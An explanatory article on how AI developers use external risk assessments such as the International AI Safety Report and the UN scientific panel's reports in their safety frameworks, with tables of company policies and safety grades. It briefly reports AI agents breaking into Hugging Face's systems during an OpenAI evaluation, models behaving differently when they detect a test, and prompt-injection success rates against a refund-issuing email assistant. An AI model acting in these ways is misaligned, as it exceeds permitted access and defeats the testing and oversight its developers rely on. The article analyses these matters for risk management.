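# How companies use external scientific assessments of AI risk in their safety practices

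## What external assessments are and whom they address

An external assessment of AI risk is a published scientific account of what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well protective measures work, written by a body outside the companies that build the systems. The body is usually an international panel or a government institute, and its findings have no legal force of their own. Most assessments cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some are synthesis reports, which review existing research across the field, and others are government test reports, which give the results of a state institute's own tests of named models.

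No company has to act on either assessment. But a company that builds or deploys these systems keeps some list of what could go wrong and has to decide which risks deserve money and staff. It can check that list against an assessment that its own employees did not write. How far it can rely on the comparison depends largely on who wrote the assessment, what procedure they followed, and which readers they wrote for.

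### Four kinds of document

People often cite assessments, guidance, company policies and laws together. The differences between them are easiest to see for a single risk, such as a chatbot helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

In an external assessment, scientists describe the evidence on a danger from AI. For example, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices cause harm. This statement describes what those companies did, without recommending what a company should do next.

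Guidance suggests a process for managing risk. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, groups this work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation following it would make somebody responsible for the weapons risk, work out where the risk arises in its products, find a way to measure it and then decide how to respond. The framework is voluntary, and NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

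In its framework, a company makes a promise, roughly of the form "if our tests show that a model gives this kind of help, we will add these protections before we release it". A law, by contrast, imposes a duty that an authority can enforce. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, whether or not they have promised to.

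The word "framework" can be confusing because it refers to both NIST's voluntary process and a company's public promise. Bengio and colleagues also note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some voluntary practices into legal requirements. Still, assessments contain no instructions, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to say that a company "complies with" them.

### The International AI Safety Report

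The best-known synthesis report began in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. In their declaration, they identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse and problems of control and cybersecurity. They also mandated a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting series, and his team published the first full edition in January 2025.

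The team added two shorter Key Updates in the autumn of 2025 because it thought the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as quoted in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The first, in October, covered progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, and the risks that follow from it, including biological risks, offensive cyber operations and the difficulty of overseeing more advanced models. The November update, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered what developers, governments and researchers were doing about those risks and how well it worked.

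The press notice for the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) is dated 3 February 2026, a couple of weeks before a summit in India where governments were to discuss the findings. Neither a third edition nor a Key Update to the second seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so the February text is probably still the latest in the series.

More than 100 experts contributed to it. A writing team of over 30 people drafted the text, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to three groups: an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). The writers considered the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate. They kept full discretion over the content,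 and the Expert Advisory Panel gave only technical feedback.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists as its nominators 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The countries include China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States, although many of the leading developers are American, and American researchers and companies took part as writers and reviewers. It would be a mistake to cite the report as the position of 29 governments, because its disclaimer leaves open whether any supporting government, individual contributor or even the chair agrees with a given statement in it. The nominations do provide some assurance that experts from very different political systems had a chance to object.

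The second edition covers less ground than the first. Its authors confined it to "emerging risks", by which they mean risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they sorted these under three headings:

- malicious use: AI-generated content in crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
- malfunctions: unreliable behaviour, and loss of control over AI systems
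- systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy

The 2026 edition omits bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. These topics were dropped because rigorous analysis was thought most useful where uncertainty was highest and other bodies were expected to cover the rest, not because the problems had shrunk. A bank that uses a language model to sort loan applications will therefore find little in the 2026 edition about discrimination, which is probably the bank's largest risk. It would be a mistake for the bank to treat the table of contents as a complete list of AI risks.

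The edition also makes no specific policy recommendations. This presumably makes it easier for experts from so many countries to work on one text, and it suits a document that has to serve governments with opposed views on regulation. Readers have to decide for themselves what to do about a finding. Even the long chapter on risk management, which has sections on current practices, technical safeguards and models that anyone can download, only surveys what people do and what the evidence shows about it.

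### The United Nations panel

Bengio's team expected a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to pick up the broader concerns. The UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 to carry out a commitment governments had made the year before in the Global Digital Compact. In February 2026, it appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from all five of the UN's regional groups, to three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised to take no instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. They do have employers, however. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes one member, Joëlle Barral, who is an executive at Google DeepMind.

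The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), much the same restraint as in the *International AI Safety Report*. Its scope is far wider, with seven domains that cover human rights, child safety, culture, agriculture, the economy and the environment as well as security and the reliability of AI systems. The mandate excludes military uses. The members wrote the report in about three months, through one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and they present it as a broad consensus, though any member may disagree on individual points. It is best read as a first survey. The panel has announced its first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International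 Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and governments are to discuss the next annual report in New York that May.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. The first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), appeared on 21 September 2026. It examines an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. According to the brief, three conditions that researchers had long warned about came together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief distinguishes what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and it does not predict a severe loss of control.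 Such briefs let the panel respond to an event within a few months, but this one was released as an advance unedited version, so a company that cites it should check later whether the wording has changed.

A company that finds the same statement in the UN report and the *International AI Safety Report* has less than two independent confirmations of it. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, at least two other panel members (Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir) were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and the UN report cites that edition as a source. Agreement between the two shows that a second group, from more countries and disciplines, reviewed the statement and accepted it, but not that anyone gathered new evidence.

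### State institutes that test models

State institutes can add new evidence because their staff run experiments on the models themselves. The two that matter most to companies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK government set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US center, also originally called the AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, which also publishes the voluntary risk management guidance. Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, often before release and under voluntary agreements with developers.

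Unlike the findings of a synthesis report, each of their test results concerns one model, in one configuration, on certain tasks, at a certain date. Such a result can be much more informative than a general statement about "leading systems" for a company that uses that model, but may be of little use to a company that uses another. The institutions behind the two kinds of publication partly overlap, since the UK institute provides the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* together with Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

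Governments also test models for purposes other than publishing the results. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. The public launch followed on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. In cases like these, officials may well give the developer information that is not made public, while a company that only buys access to the model has to rely on public information.

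### From a report for governments to a decision in a company

All these bodies write mainly for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues say they aim to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel takes up the same dilemma and addresses its evidence to the UN's member states. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the trade-off behind such bodies in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence if anyone is to believe them, a trade-off that does not include the needs of a company's safety team.

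External assessments do give companies some role. When the UN panel published its brief in September, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier AI laboratories to engage with it, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports, but as contributors of knowledge. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources goes further in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page it last updated in June 2026. It concludes that because future progress is uncertain, developers, too, need appropriate risk management practices. This is a sensible reading, but the department inferred it from a text that makes no recommendations. Companies have to make the same kind of inference for themselves from each finding.

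Developers of the most capable models can most naturally use the result in their frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The company first names the dangers it will track, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each danger it sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Safeguards are measures that make harm from the model less likely or less severe. The company then tests its models, normally before release, and compares the results with the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, or if the tests cannot rule this out, the company applies the safeguards the policy prescribes for that level. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models might help with biological weapons. Bengio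 and colleagues write in the Second Key Update that all three reported tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring as a precaution. Developers usually combine several such measures, from training through to monitoring after release, so that one can catch what another misses. At least 12 companies had such a framework by the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year before. However, each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

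An assessment can inform several of these steps. It may include a danger that the company does not track, or give reason to think that a threshold is too high or a safeguard is weaker than the company assumed. But it will not contain the threshold itself. Most companies that use AI have no frontier safety framework, only a risk register, which is an internal list of risks with an owner, a rating and planned measures for each.

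Companies have to do some work to apply an external assessment to their own products. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts succeed about half the time at prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. For a minister, this figure describes the state of the technology, but a company has to work out the risk to its own product. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming customer email and can issue refunds. Anyone can write to it as often as they like. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker who sent fifty emails would get through about 97% of the time. The 97% is not a forecast for this assistant, because real attempts are not independent (attackers learn from failures, and some methods never work on a given model)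 and the reported figure rests on developers' own results for models released no later than July 2025. But the calculation shows which facts the company needs about its own product, namely how many messages one sender can get in front of the model, how large a refund the assistant can grant without a human, and how the assistant fares when the company's own testers attack it. The assessment contains none of these facts, and the company can't rate the entry in its risk register without them.

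## What company documents show about their use of assessments

A company can use external assessments without telling anyone, so outsiders have to rely on what it publishes. The large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, answers to questionnaires from international organisations, and system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. But they write very little about external assessments. No company's framework seems to name the *International AI Safety Report*, and companies that mention outside research in general terms rarely explain how they used it.

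### Four steps of use

A company that "uses" an assessment might have cited it in a footnote or cancelled a launch over it. It helps to separate four steps, each of which takes more evidence to establish than the one before:

1. Naming: the company mentions the assessment in a public document.
2. Sourcing: it draws on the assessment when it compiles its list of risks.
3. Changing a measure: it changes a test, a capability threshold or a safeguard because of a finding.
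4. Changing a release: it delays, restricts or cancels a release because of a finding.

Suppose an assessment reports that some models can tell a test from real use, which can make test results misleading. A company names the assessment if it cites this finding in the introduction to its framework. It goes further if it adds "model behaves differently under test" to its risk register and gives the assessment as the source. It changes a measure if its testers then rerun a safety test in a setting that looks like ordinary customer traffic, and it changes a release if it holds the model back until they finish.

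The last two steps require evidence that a company acted because of an assessment, which public documents rarely provide. In 2025, three developers added safeguards against biological misuse in response to their own tests, and Bengio and colleagues based their account in the Second Key Update on the developers' reports. A reader who finds the same concern in the update and in the company documents might wrongly conclude that the companies had followed the scientists.

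### What the frameworks cite

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. The December 2025 edition of its comparison of these frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twelve companies, several of which have since revised theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published new documents after the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, so they had the opportunity to cite it.

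| Company | Document | Outside sources named, and what for | External assessment named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | RAND's security levels, as a yardstick for protecting models from theft | Not in the main text |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | An ISO standard, the NIST framework and METR's original proposal, as influences; feedback from governments, academics and industry, to identify risks | Not in the chapter on assessing and reducing risk |
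| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | The wider discussion of such frameworks, as background | Not in the opening statement of influences |
| Amazon, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Versions in METR's December 2025 comparison | Outside experts, for designing tests (Magic) | Not in the passages on thresholds that METR quotes |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | Versions in METR's December 2025 comparison | Not established | Not established; METR finds no capability thresholds in these three |

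So no framework is known to cite the international report. The evidence is fairly solid for Anthropic and OpenAI. For most of the other companies, it consists of short passages, some from versions the companies have since replaced, and a full search of all twelve documents could still find a citation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company made a large change to its commitments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, three weeks after the international report appeared, and gave up its earlier commitment to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might end up less safe. This reason is an argument about competition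 and does not rest on a finding from an external assessment.

A citation is perhaps more likely to appear in the Risk Reports that Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months. In them, Anthropic must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess and what evidence it considered about each model. It also plans to have outside reviewers comment on some of the reports, but they would judge one company's reasoning at its request rather than survey the whole field.

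OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its approach to severe risks, and its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement of the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) calls the earlier one the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the sources of its list of risks in more detail than Anthropic's policy does. OpenAI starts from its own research and, "where appropriate", adds feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the US government, the European Commission and other agencies. When it analyses a risk, it also draws on literature reviews and other external research. This research could include synthesis reports, but OpenAI does not give titles. Feedback from a government agency could also be informal, such as a phone call, rather than a published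 assessment.

Google DeepMind is vaguer still about its use of outside assessments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes itself as "informed by the broader conversation" on frameworks of this kind. That conversation is more about how companies should organise such a policy than about what scientists have found about the risks. The company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, adds that the company involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

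For the smaller developers, the lack of thresholds matters more than the lack of citations. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. These three companies have no thresholds to change in response to a finding, but it could still lead them to change a test or a safeguard.

A state institute's test results would normally appear in the system card of the model it tested rather than in a framework.

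The US government's interventions over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 do not belong on the fourth step, because neither company decided to wait because of a published finding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

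### METR's example framework

The only framework known to name the *International AI Safety Report* is a template that METR wrote for developers to copy or alter, not a company's own document. In the older version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, from April 2025, a hypothetical developer's practices "draw inspiration from international documents such as" the G7's guiding principles on AI and the international report. METR based the text mainly on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and notes that it does not represent METR's view of an ideal framework. The quoted sentence is therefore not evidence of industry practice.

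A real company that adopted the sentence would commit itself to very little. In the template's chapters on cyberattacks and on weapons, METR supports particular points with particular sources. For example, it warns that an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and give them to different models, and it cites a paper on this. It takes its security goals from a RAND report. METR names the international report but does not use it to support any threshold, test or safeguard in those chapters, so a reader could not point to anything there that would have been different without it.

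METR rewrote the template after the EU had finished its code. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), last updated that August, no longer mentions the international report in its chapter on identifying risks. Instead, the hypothetical developer reviews a broad range of possible harms using information that does not depend on any one model, data from monitoring and incident reports, and material from regulators and research institutes. METR's examples of these regulators and institutes are the EU AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts (an EU body, separate from the UN's panel) and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which includes the British institute.

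The August wording does not mention any report by title, but it requires more of a company. The developer must use the institutes' information for a specific task, and it promises to describe in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or left out each one. An outsider could then check whether a model card failed to mention a risk that an institute had publicly warned about.

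The same version shows well how a company can prepare for a finding that should change a threshold. METR assumes that a model reaches a dangerous level of capability for biological weapons if it does about as well on certain tests as three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), whose developers had added safeguards as a precaution. The assumption holds unless future evidence, such as a laboratory study of uplift (how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it), indicates otherwise. A company that writes its threshold this way has decided in advance what would make it reconsider, which makes such a study harder to ignore once it is published. But the starting point is again the judgement of three companies about their own models.

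### What companies tell the OECD and their customers

Developers have also answered questions about their practices through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in 2023. As part of this process, the OECD invites organisations to report voluntarily how they identify and manage AI risks. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They ranged from multinational technology companies to small advisory, research and educational institutions.

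OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* condenses these reports into ten findings. The reporting organisations generally classify risks using frameworks such as the OECD's own AI principles and the EU's AI Act. Developers of highly capable models have thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. None of the ten findings mentions scientific assessments. This is partly because the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was less than three months old when the OECD published the submissions.

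Some organisations told the OECD that they took part in the reporting as a diplomatic signal that they agree with international norms, and others wanted to prepare for regulation or reassure clients. Companies with these motives have reason to mention a well-known international document whether or not anyone on their safety teams has read it. However, several participants found that reporting unexpectedly improved communication between their technical, legal and executive staff. They also objected strongly to any ranking of the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty.

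Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how far such a document goes. Microsoft lists six ways in which it identifies and ranks AI risks:

- threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker or a failure could cause harm
- impact assessments
- customer feedback
- lessons from incidents
- external research
- red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose

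Microsoft lists external research as one of six things that it says inform its planning, its safeguards and its decisions about whether deploying a model is appropriate. Taken literally, this means external research could affect whether Microsoft releases a model. But the company names no research that has done so, and we can't tell from the list how much weight it gives external research.

Microsoft is more specific in other answers. Outside experts advised it on which high-risk capabilities to track, and others wrote prompts for its tests. It links to two scientific papers where it discusses the limits of current benchmarks. In its answer on security, it writes that it has invested more in tools for continuous evaluation, building on its own research and on "learnings from external reports". This is probably the closest any of these company documents comes to the third step, because Microsoft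 gives outside reports as part of the reason for an actual change. But it does not say which reports, and the passage is about the security of its technology in general, not about AI risk.

Some companies comment on the international report outside their formal policies. After the 2026 edition came out, IBM published an article on what the report means for businesses, including interviews with two of its staff and several other contributors to the report. Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher who had reviewed the report, highlighted its finding that AI capabilities are "jagged", very strong in some areas and unreliable in others. He concluded that companies should build their systems from separate AI calls and verify each one. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI governance, took from the report that safety now depends on the whole system around a model. She thinks human approval becomes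 symbolic if approvers are overloaded or lack the right information.

Both also criticised the report. Rossi thought it neglected what happens inside organisations, where people have to keep up safety work under business pressure, and Varshney wanted more on the loss of human agency. Their comments show that they know the text well, but the article does not describe any test, safeguard or product that IBM changed because of the report, and it ends with advertising for IBM's governance software. Varshney and Rossi may well have held these views before the report appeared.

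### The AI Safety Index

Companies describe themselves favourably, so readers may want an outside judgement of how well they manage risk. The best-known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute published the fourth edition in July 2026.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. They arranged the material under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in domains that matched their expertise. They used absolute standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade. It uses the American scale, where 4.0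 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | No |
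| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The table does not rank companies by how seriously they take the science, because none of the index's 37 indicators measures whether a company uses external assessments. The closest indicator covers how a company identifies risks and counts literature review as one method, alongside red teaming and threat modelling. Anthropic could have earned its B- for safety frameworks even if no one there had read the international report, and the four companies without a published framework (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) could have read it closely.

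The graders also come from much the same circles as the people who write the assessments. Among the seven, Stuart Russell is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK institute. The grades are therefore not fully independent of the assessments, though that doesn't make them wrong. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute that publishes the grades has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. That seems fair for safeguards in a finished product, but less so for the missing framework, which Mistral could publish however it distributes its models.

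The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Anthropic would answer with its argument about competition, but a reader can find that argument convincing and still conclude that a framework is weak evidence of what a company will do a year later. Statements about outside sources are weak evidence for the same reason. A company that wrote today that it reviews each new edition of the international report could remove that sentence from the next version of its framework, and Anthropic has published five versions of its policy since February.

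Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. One might claim the same kind of influence for the international report. The evidence for Tegmark's claim is thin. He points out that more than half of the companies answered the survey, after little or no interest in the beginning. Answering shows that a company cares about its grade, or about how refusing would look, but not whether anyone there changed a safeguard.

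### Why a missing citation proves little

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the main weakness of all such research is its dependence on what companies choose to disclose. An outsider often can't tell whether a company does little or just doesn't disclose what it does. For instance, the institute had to leave out spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely publish it.

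A missing citation is weaker evidence that a company doesn't use the international report if companies that use it rarely cite it. Suppose that half of all developers use the report for their risk lists, and that one in five of those users, and no non-users, would mention it in a framework. If a framework does not mention the report, the probability that the company uses it falls only from 50% to about 44%. Even if six of the twelve companies with frameworks used the report, there would be roughly a one in four chance that none of the twelve frameworks mentioned it. If four in five users would mention it, a missing citation would lower the probability of use to about 17%. I have no data for any of these rates, and nor does anyone else outside the companies, but frameworks cite so little that one in five seems closer to the truth. A missing citation would count for more in a document that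 explains a particular release decision in detail.

Companies would use an external assessment mostly in internal documents and decisions. For example, passages METR quotes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework show that the company sends its threat models to an internal Safety Advisory Group for approval. Risk registers are also internal, and Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions. According to the OECD, companies that sell mainly to other businesses tend to disclose information through contracts, which only the customer sees. A safety team may also cite the studies behind a synthesis report rather than the report itself, as Microsoft did with its two papers on benchmarks.

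Ideas also reach companies without attribution. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in almost the same words as METR's August 2025 template, including the phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Neither document cites a source there. Both organisations wrote with the EU's Code of Practice in mind, so the wording very probably comes from it. A finding from the international report could reach a company the same way, through a code, an industry body or an employee who commented on the draft. The company might then change a safeguard without anyone there thinking of the report as the reason.

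Companies may also have a motive not to disclose which assessments they use. A company that cites a report for its list of risks invites questions about the findings it did not act on, and its lawyers may prefer a phrase like "external research". To let outsiders verify its use of an assessment, a company would need only a dated line in a change log that gives the finding, the edition it came from, and the test or safeguard it changed in response.

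## Reading a finding before relying on it

Before a company can record that a finding led it to change a safeguard, someone there has to establish what the finding actually is. That takes some care, because a long report repeats its main findings in slightly different words, and summaries and news articles then drop more of the detail. Five steps are usually enough:

1. Find the exact claim in the main text of the report, not in its summary or in press coverage.
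2. Follow the citation to the study or document behind it.
3. Note which models the researchers tested, who or what was in the sample, and when they did the work.
4. Read what the writers themselves describe as the gap in the evidence.
5. Write down what the finding leaves open about the company's own model.

The first step guards against other people's errors. For example, Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) lists the environment as a subject of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, although the report leaves it out. The article also changes the report's "systematic data" on harms to "systemic data", which is confusing because "systemic risks" is one of the report's three main headings.

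A report's own summaries can also be unclear. In the key points of their section on human autonomy, Bengio and colleagues write that clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. The main text specifies three months, but neither passage makes clear whether the 6% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If the clinicians had been finding tumours in 30% of patients, a fall of six percentage points would bring the rate to 24%, while a relative fall of 6% would bring it to about 28%. A hospital deciding how often its doctors should practise without AI needs to know which is meant, and has to check the study to find out.

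### Help for novices with biological weapons

A harder case is the statement that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues make it at least six times in the 2026 edition, in different wordings. In the list of key developments, the developers could not rule out that the models would "meaningfully" help, while in the executive summary any help would count. In the introduction, they could not "confidently" rule it out. The key points of the section on biological and chemical risks refer to "(some) recent models", so the developers did not add these safeguards to everything they released. The version in the main text of that section is the one to use, because it is the only one of the six with citations.

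All five citations are to documents in which developers describe their own models: Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A box summarises most of them and shows that the developers reached somewhat different conclusions.

| Developer | Model | What the developer concluded | What it did |
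|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | No definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but further testing might find some | Released a model under its AI Safety Level 3 for the first time |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking | No definitive evidence, but treated both as "High capability" as a precaution | Activated the safeguards for that level for the first time |
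| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk | Added further measures against misuse |

The phrase "could not rule out" fits Anthropic's account best. Google DeepMind had an early warning, which presumably means the model was approaching a threshold. None of the three entries mentions novices. OpenAI's definition of high capability, as quoted in the box, covers models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", which could just as well describe helping a trained biologist. Readers who need to know whether each developer had novices or experts in mind have to check the developers' documents.

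The third step is to note the models, the sample and the date. The models all date from 2025, and the writers considered only research published before that December. The statement has no sample because it reports companies' decisions, not experimental results.

Experiments do appear later in the same section, with mixed results. In one uplift study, reported in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 (one of the five documents above), people who used models without the usual safeguards did substantially better at stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. Bengio and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so a reader has to get both from the card. Earlier uplift studies found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant, but they had few participants, who may not have been representative,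 and they tested older models.

A researcher who reports no significant effect and a developer who reports that a large one can't be ruled out may both be describing the same data truthfully. Suppose that ten novices attempt a stand-in task with an AI model and ten attempt it without, and that four in the first group and two in the second succeed. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% margin of error is about 39 points either way. The data are compatible both with the model making no difference and with it raising the success rate from 20% to almost 80%. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to about 12 points, and the researcher and the developer would have to agree that the model helped with the task.

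So the statement about safeguards describes uncertainty and how companies responded to it, not a measured effect. It would be wrong to cite the 2026 report in a risk register for the claim "AI models help novices make biological weapons", or to conclude from it that the developers had found nothing to worry about. How often developers fail to rule out harm depends on their standards and tests as well as their models. A developer that demands strong evidence of safety will fail to rule out harm more often than one that accepts weaker evidence, and a poor test can't rule out much.

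Bengio and colleagues also explain why better measurements are scarce. Researchers who study weapons development could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they often use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Governments keep much of the relevant data secret. Developers report their results in varying detail or withhold them, and they generally test one tool at a time, although a real attacker might combine several. As a result, it is unclear whether the tests understate or overstate the danger. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or people who already have the expertise.

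The last step depends on the company. Take a firm that sells a chatbot for laboratory staff, built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Its note on the finding might contain these points:

- None of the five documents covers the firm's model. The finding is no evidence that this model helps novices, and no evidence that it doesn't.
- The developers acted on a doubt. None of them established how much likelier a novice becomes to succeed in making an actual weapon.
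- The developers' added safeguards included filters on what users ask and what the model answers. The firm has to find out whether its own product has any, because users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model.
- All five documents date from 2025, and the firm's model may be more capable than the ones they describe.

With this note on file, the firm can cite the finding as a reason to test its chatbot, but not as a substitute for testing it.

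### Evidence from the companies themselves

The 2026 report's reference list marks "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. Bengio and colleagues define these as papers that a for-profit AI company published, or that have more than half of their authors at such a company. All five documents cited for the statement on biological weapons carry the asterisk. In the whole section on biological and chemical risks, 18 of the 81 references (22%) carry it. So do 108 (about 26%) of the first 419 entries in the full list of 1,451. The share may well differ in the rest of the list, since the opening chapter cites many announcements of new models.

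The claims that the marked references support matter more than the number of those references. In the biology section, most of the sources on topics such as DNA screening and disease surveillance have no asterisk, but company documents supply much of the evidence most relevant to a safety team. These documents include the five system cards and similar documents, as well as Anthropic's own uplift study, which found a large effect. A graph comparing models with human experts on weapons-related tests draws on four documents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main exception, whose reference has no asterisk, is a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

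The asterisk is an imperfect guide, however. The list includes DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model twice, as a preprint with an asterisk and as a *Nature* article without one, although the named authors are largely the same. The definition also leaves out research that companies fund but others carry out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, co-funded another uplift study of novices, but the study's reference has no asterisk. It is safest to treat a count of asterisks as a minimum.

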